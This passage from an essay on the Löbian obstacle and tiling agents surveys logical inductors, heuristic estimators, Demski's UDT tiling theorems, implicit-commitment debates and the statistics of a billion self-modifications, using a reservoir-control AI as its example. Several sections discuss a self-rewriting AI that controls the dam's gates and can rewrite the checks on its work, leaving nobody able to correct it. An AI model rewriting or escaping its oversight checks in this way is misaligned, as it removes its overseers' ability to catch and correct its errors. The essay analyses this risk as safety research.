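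In the digit of pi example, with p = 0.99, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to later becoming more than 99 per cent confident. By the theorem, it should now assign at least about 9.9 per cent to both becoming that confident and being right. Its probability of being right, if it becomes that confident, is therefore at least about 99 per cent.

The market picture shows roughly why this holds. Suppose the inductor persistently sold "φ_n, and I will later give φ_n more than 0.99" for less than 0.99 times the price of "I will later give φ_n more than 0.99". A trader could buy one unit of the first and sell 0.99 units of the second. If the later confidence appears on day f(n), the trader can sell the first for more than 0.99 and settle the second for 0.99. If it does not appear, both are worthless. The trader keeps the original price difference either way and could repeat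 the trade for unlimited profit, so the inductor can make this mistake for a while but not forever.

The test is gradual because of self-reference. Let φ_n be "on day f(n), I will give this sentence a probability of at most 0.99". If the inductor gives it more than 0.99 on that day, the sentence is false. With a sharp cut-off, the theorem would require the inductor to trust a later belief that is provably wrong, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls the sharp version "false and undesirable". As in the reflection principle, the reasoner keeps its trust by giving up exact knowledge of where a probability lies.

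This is general trust, which the proof-based parent could not have, and the inductor's later self is no weaker than its present one. Unlike Christiano's assignment, the inductor is also computable.

But the theorem concerns only the long run. It does not give a day by which the trust becomes reliable, and as Demski and colleagues point out, an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also guarantees little about increasingly rare events. If the probability of the later confidence shrinks to zero, so do both sides of the inequality, and it holds whether or not the confidence would be justified.

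The theorem also covers only beliefs, but the reservoir program has to act. Even if the parent trusts a later belief that the child's schedule is safe, it still has to compare what would happen if it switched the child on with what would happen if it left the child off. The market gives poor guidance about options the agent never takes, because bets on their outcomes never pay out. Trust in one's own later beliefs also doesn't automatically extend to a child that starts with different beliefs.

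### Heuristic estimators

Christiano later worked with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which describes a different kind of reasoner called a heuristic estimator. It gives a best guess about a sentence even without any arguments, and revises the guess as arguments come in, whereas a proof checker stays neutral until it is given a proof. If the estimator has no information about how two events are related, it treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

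Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest a way for such an estimator to trust itself. Suppose it is given an argument that there is a second argument which would convince it that the water will stay low. It should then raise its estimate without waiting to see the second argument. They argue that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, because the estimator treats the existence of an argument as a reason to change its estimate, and this does not commit it to a high probability for the conditional "if a convincing argument exists, then its conclusion is true". The estimator would therefore give up the third assumption in the graded version of Löb's argument, replacing trust in a sentence with a rule for revising estimates.

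They try the idea on the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that, for each finite set of its own axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that the set is consistent. (Sergei Artemov builds on the corresponding fact about Peano arithmetic.) A self-trusting estimator could go further. It would conclude from the existence of these proofs that each finite set is almost surely consistent. Since there are only countably many such sets, it could then conclude that almost surely all of them are consistent, and so is ZFC. If someone later derived a contradiction from ZFC, the estimator would withdraw the conclusion.

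Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this part of their paper speculative and advise most readers to skip it. They list six properties that any reasonable estimator should have, such as giving sums the right expected value, and know of no estimator that has all six. Self-trust has been proved for logical inductors, but for heuristic estimators we know only that the usual argument against it does not seem to apply, which is much weaker evidence that self-trust is possible.

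### When new evidence overturns an approval

Probabilistic reasoning also introduces the problem that Yudkowsky ranked above the Löbian obstacle. A neglected fact can overturn an argument that a replacement is *probably* safe, but not a proof that it is safe. A heuristic estimator therefore has to weigh a whole set of arguments, whereas a proof checker needs only one.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives an example. Among the numbers up to N, roughly one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of neighbouring primes up to N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculation that gave a probability of 1 accounted for bad luck, but not for the possibility of an argument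 that nobody had yet considered.

The reservoir parent can make the same mistake. Suppose it estimates a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous storm and a 1 per cent chance that the gates lose power. It treats these as independent, so it puts the risk of both at one in 10,000 and approves a child whose design tolerates that risk. The child later discovers that storms bring down the power line, so the risk of both is about one in 100. It may then reject its own design, which the parent approved.

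This makes it harder for the parent to vouch for a line of successors. The parent can read the child's code and learn that the child approves only designs it considers 99 per cent safe. But the parent can't tell what the child will base that figure on, or whether this will lead the child to approve designs the parent would have been right to refuse.

A parent that reasons with probabilities also has to consider how its child searched for evidence, as well as how strong the evidence looks. If the child checks schedules with a test that passes 1 per cent of dangerous ones by mistake, and it tries a thousand dangerous schedules, about ten will pass. Searching longer for proofs in T does not create this problem if T is sound, because T then contains no proof that a dangerous schedule is safe.

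But the parent has no reason to distrust a child merely because it may change its mind. The parent would want the child to abandon the design after learning about the power line. An ideal reasoner's current probability is already the average of the probabilities it might hold after learning more, so it never expects its opinion to move in a particular direction. A reasoner with limited computing time falls short of this because it can't average over arguments it hasn't thought of. Self-trust in logical inductors addresses part of the problem, since it covers later beliefs that result from further thought, but again only in the long run.

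### Demski's tiling theorems

An agent can also trust its later self's beliefs and still want to change how that self will act. Demski and colleagues discuss counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent updates its probabilities, sees only a loss of $10, and refuses. So before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. It distrusts its later self's decision even though its probabilities are correct throughout and the problem doesn't involve Löb's theorem.

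Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is one response. A UDT agent judges each action by the probabilities it started with. It chooses the response to its present observation that it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10. New evidence can affect what it does without changing the probabilities it uses to compare policies.

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport prove that, under certain assumptions, UDT agents do not strictly prefer to modify themselves. Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. It assumes that only outward behaviour affects the result, so any plan that includes self-modification has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has chosen everything in advance does not rely on any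 later reasoning. By the Vingean principle, a useful result has to cover successors whose choices the agent can't yet predict.

Their main theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. Suppose that in March the reservoir program can either force itself to use a particular gate setting in April or leave the choice until then. The proof compares these two options in four steps.

1. Forcing a setting is worth the same as freely choosing that setting in April.
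2. That is worth no more than the best setting the program could name in March.
3. The program expects "whichever setting turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best one it can name.
4. The program is certain that in April it will choose by its usual rule, and that this choice will also be the best one to combine with what it does in March.

So leaving the decision until April is worth at least as much as forcing it. The program reaches this conclusion without knowing which setting it will choose or using the soundness schema.

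Step 3 is an assumption, and it takes the place of soundness in the original problem. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. The last step also needs an assumption, because choices made separately can be poorly coordinated. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects the other choice to be red, it chooses red and gets $5, so it would do better to force itself to choose green both times.

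The theorem also applies only to modifications that change a single response and cannot lead to further modifications. It covers fixing one gate setting, but not the builder, whose purpose is to keep replacing its own code. Demski and colleagues think researchers can relax this restriction a good deal, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

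Applying the result to a logical inductor brings back the problem of overturned approvals in another form. UDT relies on the agent's original probabilities, but an inductor's first probabilities may be nonsense. The agent will then judge badly if it keeps using them, but if it adopts better ones as it thinks, it no longer applies one fixed standard. Demski and Martín Soto earlier specified a version of UDT for inductors, but Demski does not consider it a very good one, and their work did not produce a tiling theorem. *Understanding Trust* offers only conjectures about how to fix the problem.

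Others have made partial attempts. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sets out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would tile. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit, but according to the post, the proof may have serious problems. In late 2024 Demski also mentioned a colleague's limited tiling result for an agent based on logical induction, which he hoped to improve on.

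*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft, claims to go much further. Its first step is easy to check. If the assumption in step 3 is wrong by at most some amount, the agent can gain at most that amount by forcing a later choice, because the proof uses the assumption only once. The draft then claims that, under further conditions, a learning agent's average error will shrink to zero over time. Even if this is right, the agent could still make an occasional ruinous mistake, and one of the draft's ways of reaching this result requires the agent to explore its options, which in the case of a dam could itself cause the disaster.

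Demski has continued to relax the assumptions in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026) described as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treated self-modification as a special class of action that always works as intended. In the new paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski (2025), in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, traces the paper to a suggestion by Garrabrant about letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate.

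A reply under *Seeking Collaborators*, apparently by Demski, explains why he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. It seems to him that probabilistic results can be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and he thinks expected value describes agents better than a proof about every action does. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents cooperate. By his own account, he knew of no one else still working on tiling in late 2024.

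MATS's *Abram Demski*, written for prospective research trainees, describes one of his current questions. He asks when a logical inductor that represents the progress of human science and philosophy should trust a separate one that represents the progress of AI. The self-trust theorem does not settle this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs.

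## Do people trust colleagues and institutions in a way that avoids it?

People cooperate without proving that anyone's reasoning is sound. A patient relies on an anaesthetist, and someone saving for retirement relies on their older self to spend the money sensibly. In 2013 Nick Beckstead counted such successes as evidence that the Löbian obstacle would not matter much in practice. He called the comparison one of "many weak arguments" and wanted a fuller discussion of it.

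Beckstead argued that if humanity counts as one entity that modifies itself, genes and culture have changed how it thinks an enormous number of times, and it still functions. They have also produced individuals who can change themselves. A person may decide never to write letters while angry, or learn to weigh some kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability), and can see that the new habit is an improvement. Evolution and culture probably produced such people through fairly simple search, without deep mathematics, so Beckstead expected AI developers to get past the problem in a similar way. His forecaster who upgrades the computer likewise expects better predictions from the new machine without first proving that its outputs are true. A participant in the thread under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* remarked that any agent that takes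 in information is modifying itself all the time.

Jonah Sinick made a similar point about goals. People's goals change, but not drastically, and determined people can usually stay close to the goals they started with. He thought the Chinese economy, if we treat higher GDP as its goal, had also kept its direction while it rebuilt itself, rather than drifting towards something random, and was getting better at doing so. He asked why an AI should find it harder to keep its goals.

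None of these examples conflicts with Löb's theorem, because no human satisfies its conditions. The examples show that a system can change itself and stay useful without proving its own soundness. To learn whether an AI could do the same when it hands over to a successor, we need to know what people rely on instead of a proof.

### What human trust depends on

Suppose the reservoir's human chief operator has to choose a deputy to take over. The chief can start with the deputy's record at a smaller dam. Ten years without a flood are evidence of good judgement, even if the chief has no idea how the deputy reaches decisions. They are weaker evidence of how the deputy will handle kinds of storm that didn't occur in that time, or how the deputy will act if their thinking changes a great deal after the promotion.

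The chief can also rework a random sample of the deputy's schedules. This is still case-by-case checking, but it supports some confidence about the schedules outside the sample. If one schedule in twenty contained a serious mistake, a hundred random checks would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding none. This calculation doesn't hold if the deputy can guess which schedules the chief will check and takes more care over those.

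A second engineer might have to countersign each schedule. This helps most when the two engineers tend to make different mistakes, as people with different training often do. Two copies of the same program miss the same errors, so a successor gains little from having a copy of itself check its work.

The deputy also has something to lose, since a flood would end their career and might lead to prosecution. The chief can therefore rely on the deputy without knowing the deputy's deeper values. But this works only while someone else has the power to impose these penalties.

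Finally, the owners can dismiss the deputy, and the night shift can telephone someone if the water is rising. The chief can risk being wrong about the deputy because others will probably have time to correct the mistake. This support probably matters most, since it makes the errors that get past the others tolerable. It is also the one an AI is most likely to lose when it hands over completely. If its successor controls the gates and can rewrite whatever checks its work, nobody can correct the successor.

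Sinick's economy keeps growing by similar means. Millions of people want higher incomes, unprofitable firms close, and officials change their policies when growth slows. No firm has to establish that the economy will still be growing in fifty years. But a single self-rewriting program has no competitors to replace it when it goes wrong, unless its designers provide them.

So people avoid the obstacle by never giving the kind of trust that the reservoir program needed. The program had to accept, in advance and permanently, everything its child would conclude, whereas the chief relies on the deputy within limits and can stop later. Designers can build the same arrangement around an AI. Safety then depends on the checks continuing to work, and the designers have to protect those checks from changes the AI makes.

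### The thesis adviser's theorem

An agent that uses only deduction has trouble using testimony, even when the witness is perfectly reliable. If another theorem prover that also reasons in T displays a useful lemma about flood waves, the reservoir program can prove that the lemma has a proof but cannot in general infer the lemma. Weaver's machine M is in the same position with its assistant.

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein discussed a form of Nik Weaver's simple rule that lets an agent act on a proof that a proof exists, or on a proof that there is a proof that a proof exists, and so on to any depth. With this rule, the program can use the theorems on the other prover's screen. But suppose the other prover also displays lemmas that it has established only at some depth, without showing the depth. The program then knows that each lemma is provable at some depth, but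 it can't use the lemma because it doesn't know which depth. Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky at first took this as a sign that the program still did not trust a reasoner just like itself. Fallenstein then told a story to suggest that the program might be right not to use such lemmas.

In a world with an infinite past, a young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says she got the theorem from her thesis adviser, who uses the same system of reasoning she does and states only what she has proved. The adviser got it from her own adviser, and the chain goes back forever. Each of them verified that the previous one reasoned correctly. The mathematician sees no problem, because in her view infinitely many people have proved the theorem, each by citing the one before.

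Everyone in the chain followed the rule "accept whatever a reasoner like me has proved", but nobody proved the theorem. The same chain would support 0 = 1. Fallenstein concluded that in any satisfactory solution to the obstacle, something has to decrease with each step back along the chain, so that the chain ends at a person who proved the theorem. This can be the strength of the theory, if each adviser reasons in a weaker theory than her student, or the depth in Weaver's rule. A prover that takes a lemma from a screen marked 1,584 must mark it at least 1,585, so anyone who traces the lemma back far enough will find an ordinary proof. Using depth has the advantage that every prover can reason in the same theory.

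Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that our world probably has no infinite past, and answered that ordinary mathematics can describe worlds that do, whether or not we live in one. If a formal system allowed the advisers' reasoning, someone could turn the story into a proof of a contradiction in that system. Löb's derivation produces a similar effect without an infinite past, because its sentence L replaces the endless chain by referring to its own provability.

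Commenters on the parable thought that real people would do better. One suggested that in an infinite history, somebody would have noticed if the theorem were false. Another replied that the advisers stand for deterministic programs, which cannot step outside their rules to question the theorem. A third proposed that an agent should keep using deduction for its own work but assign a probability to whatever it hears from others. A statement would become less credible each time it was passed on, until someone needed it badly enough to ask for the proof, check it, and become a new authority on the matter.

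If each retelling has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, the probability that the theorem survives a hundred retellings intact is about 37 per cent. If every tenth person checks the proof, the probability never falls below 90 per cent. In the infinite chain, where nobody checks anything, the probability is zero, so the mathematician's evidence is worthless. Declining confidence therefore meets Fallenstein's condition that something must run out. The proposal also resembles what mathematicians do, although, as the commenter admitted, people often don't find out where the proof is.

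But it is hard to separate an agent's own work from what it hears from others. A commenter imagined a program that finds a proof, saves the note "a proof of X exists" to disk, and restarts. When it reads the note, it is relying on an earlier run of the same code. Somebody could have edited the disk, and the program can rule this out only by repeating the reasoning, so its memory is a kind of testimony too. Another commenter concluded that a careful reasoner should doubt its own results as much as those of an equally good colleague. This lowers the agent's confidence in itself and makes the whole agent probabilistic, and logicians have found limits on how far such agents can trust themselves.

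Earlier in the discussion, a commenter called the whole argument fragile because any real theorem prover has some chance of error. A researcher from MIRI agreed that real reasoners would need probabilities, but replied that nobody yet had a good account of how to assign them to mathematical statements. An AI that reads another AI's source code would probably still use deduction to reason about the code, but it would need probabilities to connect the result to the physical machine, whose processor can fail.

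### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Yudkowsky's main reply to Beckstead was that people can't read their own source code, and if they saw it, they wouldn't understand it well enough to notice a Löbian obstacle. Mathematicians accept principles stronger than the standard axioms of set theory, but nobody can write down exactly what they would accept, or predict what would happen if a surgeon altered one neural circuit. Stating the soundness schema for a reasoner requires a definition of what that reasoner proves. The obstacle therefore appears in systems that are weak but precisely described, and people don't encounter it because they have no such description of themselves.

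This explains why human success is poor evidence about an AI that reasons from a known set of axioms, but it does not show that every advanced AI will reason that way. If an AI's designers could not say what it would believe, it would be more like a person, and like a person it would not know what an edit to its own workings might do.

Another participant questioned whether the human record was a success at all. Many people of earlier ages would have regarded modern people as monstrous, and from their point of view the future was lost, because nothing in the process of change preserved their values. When Beckstead counted successful modifications, he was counting changes that left people able to think and act. A designer who wants an AI to keep a particular goal needs a stricter test. Generations of dam operators could each hand over to a sensible successor while the staff as a whole came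 to care more about electricity and less about floods. Sinick's observation that determined people keep their goals covers a single lifetime. Some of the change in human values has surely been for the better, but that is little comfort to someone whose aim is to keep a goal fixed. (Yudkowsky also objected that people make far fewer changes to themselves than an AI might.)

People can also do something without being able to explain why it works. In a reply to Wei Dai, Fallenstein granted that evolution had to produce creatures that can plan and predict their own behaviour, but pointed out that it did not have to make them extremely reliable at it. Fallenstein doubted that understanding how evolution did this would bring researchers close to a design that could keep its goals through a long series of rewrites. A commenter who supported MIRI's work argued more generally that people reason without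 understanding reasoning, so their ability to do it does not show a designer how to build a system that can.

That last argument proves less than it seems to. Beckstead and Sinick were predicting that developers would succeed by trial and error, as evolution did, so they did not need a blueprint. But the lack of an explanation limits how far anyone can rely on the result in new conditions. The chief operator has the same difficulty with the deputy's record.

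### Could the first AI solve the problem later?

Fallenstein's view of evolution prompted Dai to argue for waiting. If people have no built-in solution and can still build a safe AI that has one, then a first safe AI without a solution could find one later. Sinick had similarly suggested to Yudkowsky that developers could build an AI with limited freedom to change itself and have it work out how to keep goals stable, or build an AI below human level and solve the problem with its help.

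Fallenstein's first answer was that this saves time only if the AI is far better than its makers at designing AI before it first rewrites itself. The answer assumes it is much easier to design an AI around a solution than to add one afterwards. Fallenstein thought it more likely that an AI would begin improving itself at or below the level of its human team. The team could keep improving the AI by hand until it was far more intelligent than they were, and then ask it to write a successor from scratch. Fallenstein did not expect this to take less work than solving the problem first.

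The second answer was that designers who waited would not be able to use mathematical logic in the obvious ways. Fallenstein doubted that imitating human reasoning, the alternative, was the easiest way to make an AI safe.

Both answers concern effort, and neither shows that Dai's plan would fail. The first also depends on a guess about the order in which an AI gains its abilities. The obstacle is a problem in logic and decision theory, and an AI might become very good at those subjects before it could design a better AI. In that case it could save its makers years of work before its first rewrite.

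A remark by Fallenstein about how an AI might solve the problem for itself gives a stronger reason for caution. The AI's distant descendants would have whatever values it held when it found the solution, even if its goals had changed by then. Another participant had a related worry, and borrowed the term "competence gap" from private correspondence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI might be good enough to improve itself but not to solve the tiling problem first, or it might accept more risk than its makers would.

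Dai's plan therefore requires the AI either to postpone rewriting itself until it has a solution or to do so under human supervision. Within those limits his argument holds, and people don't need a solution before they can build a first safe AI.

### Does accepting a theory commit a person to its soundness?

Morgan Rogers argued that any agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes that the reasoning is sound. Philosophers of logic have debated a similar claim about people and mathematical theories. Someone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) would find it odd to add that PA might be inconsistent, or that some of its theorems might be false. But PA proves neither its consistency nor its soundness, so it is unclear what gives this person the right to believe either. The logician Solomon Feferman held that a person who accepts a theory "ought to accept" such statements, which logicians call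 reflection principles, on the same grounds. The soundness schema is one of these principles.

Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, gives a short argument for a view close to Feferman's. Suppose you are mathematically certain of the axioms of T, meaning that you have no mathematical reason to doubt any of them, but you do have a reason to doubt □φ → φ. Then there must be some plausible case in which T proves φ and φ is false. Anything provable from true axioms is true, so in that case one of the axioms is false. But you have no reason to doubt any axiom, so there is no such plausible case. You are therefore in a position to be certain of every instance of the soundness schema. Brauer adds that you must be able to recognise the description of T inside □ as a description of what you accept.

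The philosopher Walter Dean denies that acceptance brings any such duty. He argues that some theories are "epistemically stable", meaning that a person can accept one of them and nothing stronger without being at fault. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean and defends the weaker claim that a person who knows PA doesn't have to believe that PA is consistent, but can come to know that PA is consistent without having justified it.

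He borrows the idea of entitlement from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Every inquiry takes some things for granted, as everyday observation takes for granted that there is an external world. According to Wright, we may rely on such a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on others that are no more secure. Horsten thinks that, for the consistency of PA, we may go beyond relying on it and believe it. He describes how a mathematician might get there:

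1. She notices that she is disposed to accept anything PA proves.
2. She realises that if she ever derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to it would collapse. She can now become more guarded about PA, or keep her full commitment and believe that PA is consistent. It would be irrational to keep full belief in the axioms while treating a contradiction as a real possibility.
3. Using Gödel's coding, she expresses her new belief as a sentence of arithmetic, which PA cannot prove.

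At the second step she forms a belief for which she has no justification. Horsten says she is still entitled to it, provided she was justified in believing the axioms. He contrasts her with a guru's follower who notices that he relies on the guru and concludes that the guru is reliable. The follower has gone through the same steps, but he is not entitled to his conclusion because he had no good reason to believe the guru in the first place.

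This limits what entitlement can do for the reservoir program. If a designer has mistyped one of its axioms, the program can still reflect on its reliance on T as the mathematician does, and it will become just as confident. Reflection entitles a well-founded reasoner to trust itself, but it does not help a reasoner find out whether it is well founded. The argument also covers only consistency, and Horsten does not claim that a similar process leads to the soundness schema.

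In his talk slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) calls the second step a sleight of hand and jokes that he would not accept it in a logic exam. He wants a proper soundness proof, which shows that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, because logicians have made bad mistakes even in writing down systems of rules. Such a proof needs a concept of truth that goes beyond T. He also gives an example of reflection going wrong. PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it refutes its own consistency, so anyone who accepts it and then also believes that it is consistent has contradicted themselves. Nobody can know a false axiom, so the example does not undermine the mathematician's entitlement, but a program that holds such an axiom cannot detect that it is an exception.

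### The stronger theory

Suppose the commitment or entitlement is real, and a reasoner adds it to T as new axioms. The reasoner now accepts the resulting theory, T+1, so the same argument leads to T+2, and so on without end.

Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai (2021) see this as an advantage in *Hypatia's silence*. They argue that if a person is justified in accepting a theory, adding its reflection principle gives a stronger theory that is also justified. Repeating this step can take a person from part of arithmetic to a substantial part of the theory of the real numbers. Their reflection principle is a single sentence, "everything the theory proves is true", so it needs a word for truth that applies to sentences containing that same word. Because of the liar paradox, they have to weaken the logic that governs this word, much as Weaver does for "assertible". They also prove that a standard theory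 of truth with ordinary logic, in which no sentence is both true and false, becomes inconsistent if one adds even the claim that every theorem of pure logic is true.

Even one step can add a lot. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives a minimum for a person's commitments from two general principles about what acceptance involves. This minimum includes the version of the soundness schema that allows number variables. On this account, anyone who accepts PA is already committed to the claim that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, although PA cannot prove it.

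Halbach's "overthinking objection" to repeating the step freely is that a reasonable theory might lead, after enough steps, to one that proves everything. If accepting the first theory committed a person to all the later ones, they would have to check that every theory in the series was consistent, not just the first.

Each reflection step lets a line of agents continue for one more generation. A parent that reflects on T reaches T+1 and can approve a child that reasons in T. The child might then reflect its way back to T+1 to avoid being weaker than its parent, but the parent would have to approve that reflection too. If the designer gives both programs a definite rule for adding reflection principles, then T and the rule together amount to one larger theory, containing everything the rule will ever let them prove. By Löb's theorem, that theory cannot prove its own soundness if it is consistent.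 So the parent cannot approve a child that follows the same rule, though it can approve one that stops reflecting at some fixed level.

Human mathematicians do not face this difficulty, because nobody has written down the rule by which they come to accept new axioms. Horsten considers how a mathematician could discover that some program lists exactly the arithmetical statements she accepts. She would have to guess which program best fits a finite number of examples, namely the axioms she believes and the theorems she has derived so far. Her reasons for believing the guess would be as fallible as the chief operator's reasons for trusting the deputy.

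## Does a demand for very high reliability bring it back?

A chief operator hands over a dam perhaps once in a career, so fallible reasons for trusting the deputy are usually good enough. But a program that rewrites itself might hand over to a successor a billion times, and Yudkowsky's main argument for using something like proof starts from this difference. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he wanted to avoid a small, separate risk of catastrophe at every self-modification, because over a long enough series such risks make a catastrophe almost certain. He denied that the purpose of proof was to feel absolutely safe.

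### A billion steps

Let p be the per-step failure probability, which is the chance that one self-modification goes catastrophically wrong, given that the earlier ones did not. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. For a billion steps this gives:

| Per-step failure probability | Chance of surviving a billion steps |
| --- | --- |
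| 1 in 10^8 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10^9 | 37% |
| 1 in 10^10 | 90% |
| 1 in 10^11 | 99% |

A probabilistic agent can consistently have 99 per cent trust in each of its beliefs, but that is far too little for a long series of rewrites. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of disaster at each rewrite has only an even chance of surviving 69 of them.

By contrast, an agent that relies on proofs runs the risk of a false axiom only once, however many changes it makes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the theory T contains a false axiom, and the agent makes a change only after proving in T that the change is safe. If the axioms are true, every proof has a true conclusion. The agent therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes.

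Yudkowsky wanted proofs only for changes that could ruin the agent, such as edits to the code that represents or interprets its goals. He had in mind an early period in which the agent edits itself inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He thought that testing a candidate's average score on a set of problems, as evolutionary algorithms do, was unsuitable for these changes. He also allowed that the eventual method might not use theorems, and might resemble logic only in that its risks do not accumulate.

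### Failure rates that fall

One participant in the thread pointed out that p can change from one step to the next. If the failure probabilities are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they sum to about 0.011. The total chance of failure cannot exceed this sum, so it stays below 2 per cent however many steps there are.

Another participant asked what would make the rates fall. Humans or lesser AIs might solve many problems for the system between changes, but the participant thought the system was unlikely to get that much help or that much time. The reply used Sinick's usual example, the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time before growing steadily. On this view, an AI's goals would become more stable by default.

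A system can last indefinitely only if its failure rate falls. As long as no single step is certain to fail, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the per-step failure probabilities have a finite sum. The agent whose only risk is a false axiom meets this condition too.

But the rates have to fall quickly, and a good record is not enough to show that they will. An observer who starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely should, after n successes, put the chance of failure at the next step at 1/(n + 2). This chance shrinks as n grows, but the sum of these chances grows without limit. Before the first step, the observer should put the chance of n successes in a row at only 1/(n + 1), which is about one in a billion for a billion steps.

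In the participant's series, the rate has already reached one in 10^11 by the tenth step. Falling rates therefore give the agent a few steps to become extremely reliable, but they do not remove the need for it. Later versions may well be better at checking their work, but their changes will also be harder to check. The first agent needs some reason to expect checking to improve faster than the difficulty grows.

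### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt knew the argument about a billion steps and thought methods other than logic could answer it. He would first try a martingale, a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Steps towards failure are balanced on average by steps away from it, which can keep the total risk low over extremely long periods even though every step involves chance.

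Wei Dai asked what the quantity would be. Fallenstein worked out a version in which a galactic civilisation wants to survive for ever. Let X(t) be the share of the universe's resources it controls at time t, from 0 to 1. If X reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy for which, given its information I_t at any time t,

E[X(t+1) | I_t] ≥ X(t).

The bound then follows in four steps.

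1. Applying the condition repeatedly gives E[X(t′) | I_t] ≥ X(t) for every later time t′.
2. X is never more than 1, and outcomes in which it is 0 add nothing to the average. So E[X(t′) | I_t] ≤ P(X(t′) > 0 | I_t).
3. Together these give P(X(t′) > 0 | I_t) ≥ X(t).
4. Because 0 is permanent, X(t′) > 0 means that no catastrophe has happened by t′. The right-hand side does not depend on t′, so the chance that none *ever* happens is also at least X(t).

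A civilisation that starts with 99 per cent of the resources therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever losing them all. For an AI, X would measure some quality of the system that reaches 0 whenever there is a catastrophe. (Steinhardt noted that a quantity with this inequality is called a submartingale. In a supermartingale the inequality points the other way, so 1 would have to stand for failure.)

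Fallenstein complained that this mostly restated the problem. The condition describes a system with a good chance of never failing, but gives no method for building one. The mathematics supports the complaint. For any system, let X(t) be the probability, given what is known at time t, that it will never fail. By the rules of probability, X is a martingale, and it drops to 0 after a catastrophe. So a suitable quantity with a high starting value exists exactly when the system is already likely to be safe.

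Steinhardt replied that a rephrasing can be important if it suggests what to try. A designer could define a function that combines the risk to humanity with how much the AI still has to learn about the world and what people want. The AI would then take only actions that do not increase this function in expectation, so it could run a small risk now if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks. This does give the designer something new, because checking the condition at each step guarantees it for the whole future without having to predict that future. Engineers already work this way with Lyapunov's method, which another participant suggested for studying the stability of goals. They show that a system is stable by finding a quantity, often resembling energy, that never increases as the system runs.

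A designer could calculate such a score from the water level for the operator, which controls the gates and cannot alter its own code. The builder is harder because it can replace any of its code and will decide for itself, using evidence the parent has not seen, whether a replacement lowers the expected score. To show that the score will not fall, the parent must assume that when the builder judges a replacement acceptable, it usually is. Steinhardt's version likewise requires probabilities that we have reason to think are accurate. The martingale argument can extend trust in single steps to the whole series, but trust in the single steps needs a separate justification.

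Another participant asked the same thing about the statistical guarantees, arguing that testing could not provide them unless the test cases and the later cases were independent draws from the same distribution, because otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. The reply was that not all statistical tests need that assumption. But every test needs some assumption that connects the tested cases to later ones.

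### Can statistics certify a rate of 10^-100?

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued about the same issue with a more extreme number. Steinhardt said that many statistical methods produce what are essentially proofs, for example that the probability of a failure is at most 10^-100. Yudkowsky asked how a test could support such a figure for a general optimisation problem without trying 10^100 examples. (The universe contains about 10^80 atoms.)

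He accepted that it was possible in some mathematical cases. If an object lacks the property we want, each trial may have an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing this. After 333 trials, the chance of missing the fault is below 10^-100. Randomised tests for prime numbers work on this principle. But a faulty gate routine has no fixed chance of revealing its fault, and may go wrong in only one situation in a trillion. If an engineer runs it n times without a failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident, by the usual rule, that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. To support a failure rate of one in 10^11, the engineer would need some 300 billion failure-free trials for every change. The trials would also have to match the conditions of use. Yudkowsky said that for a rate of 10^-100, they would have to match to the hundredth decimal place.

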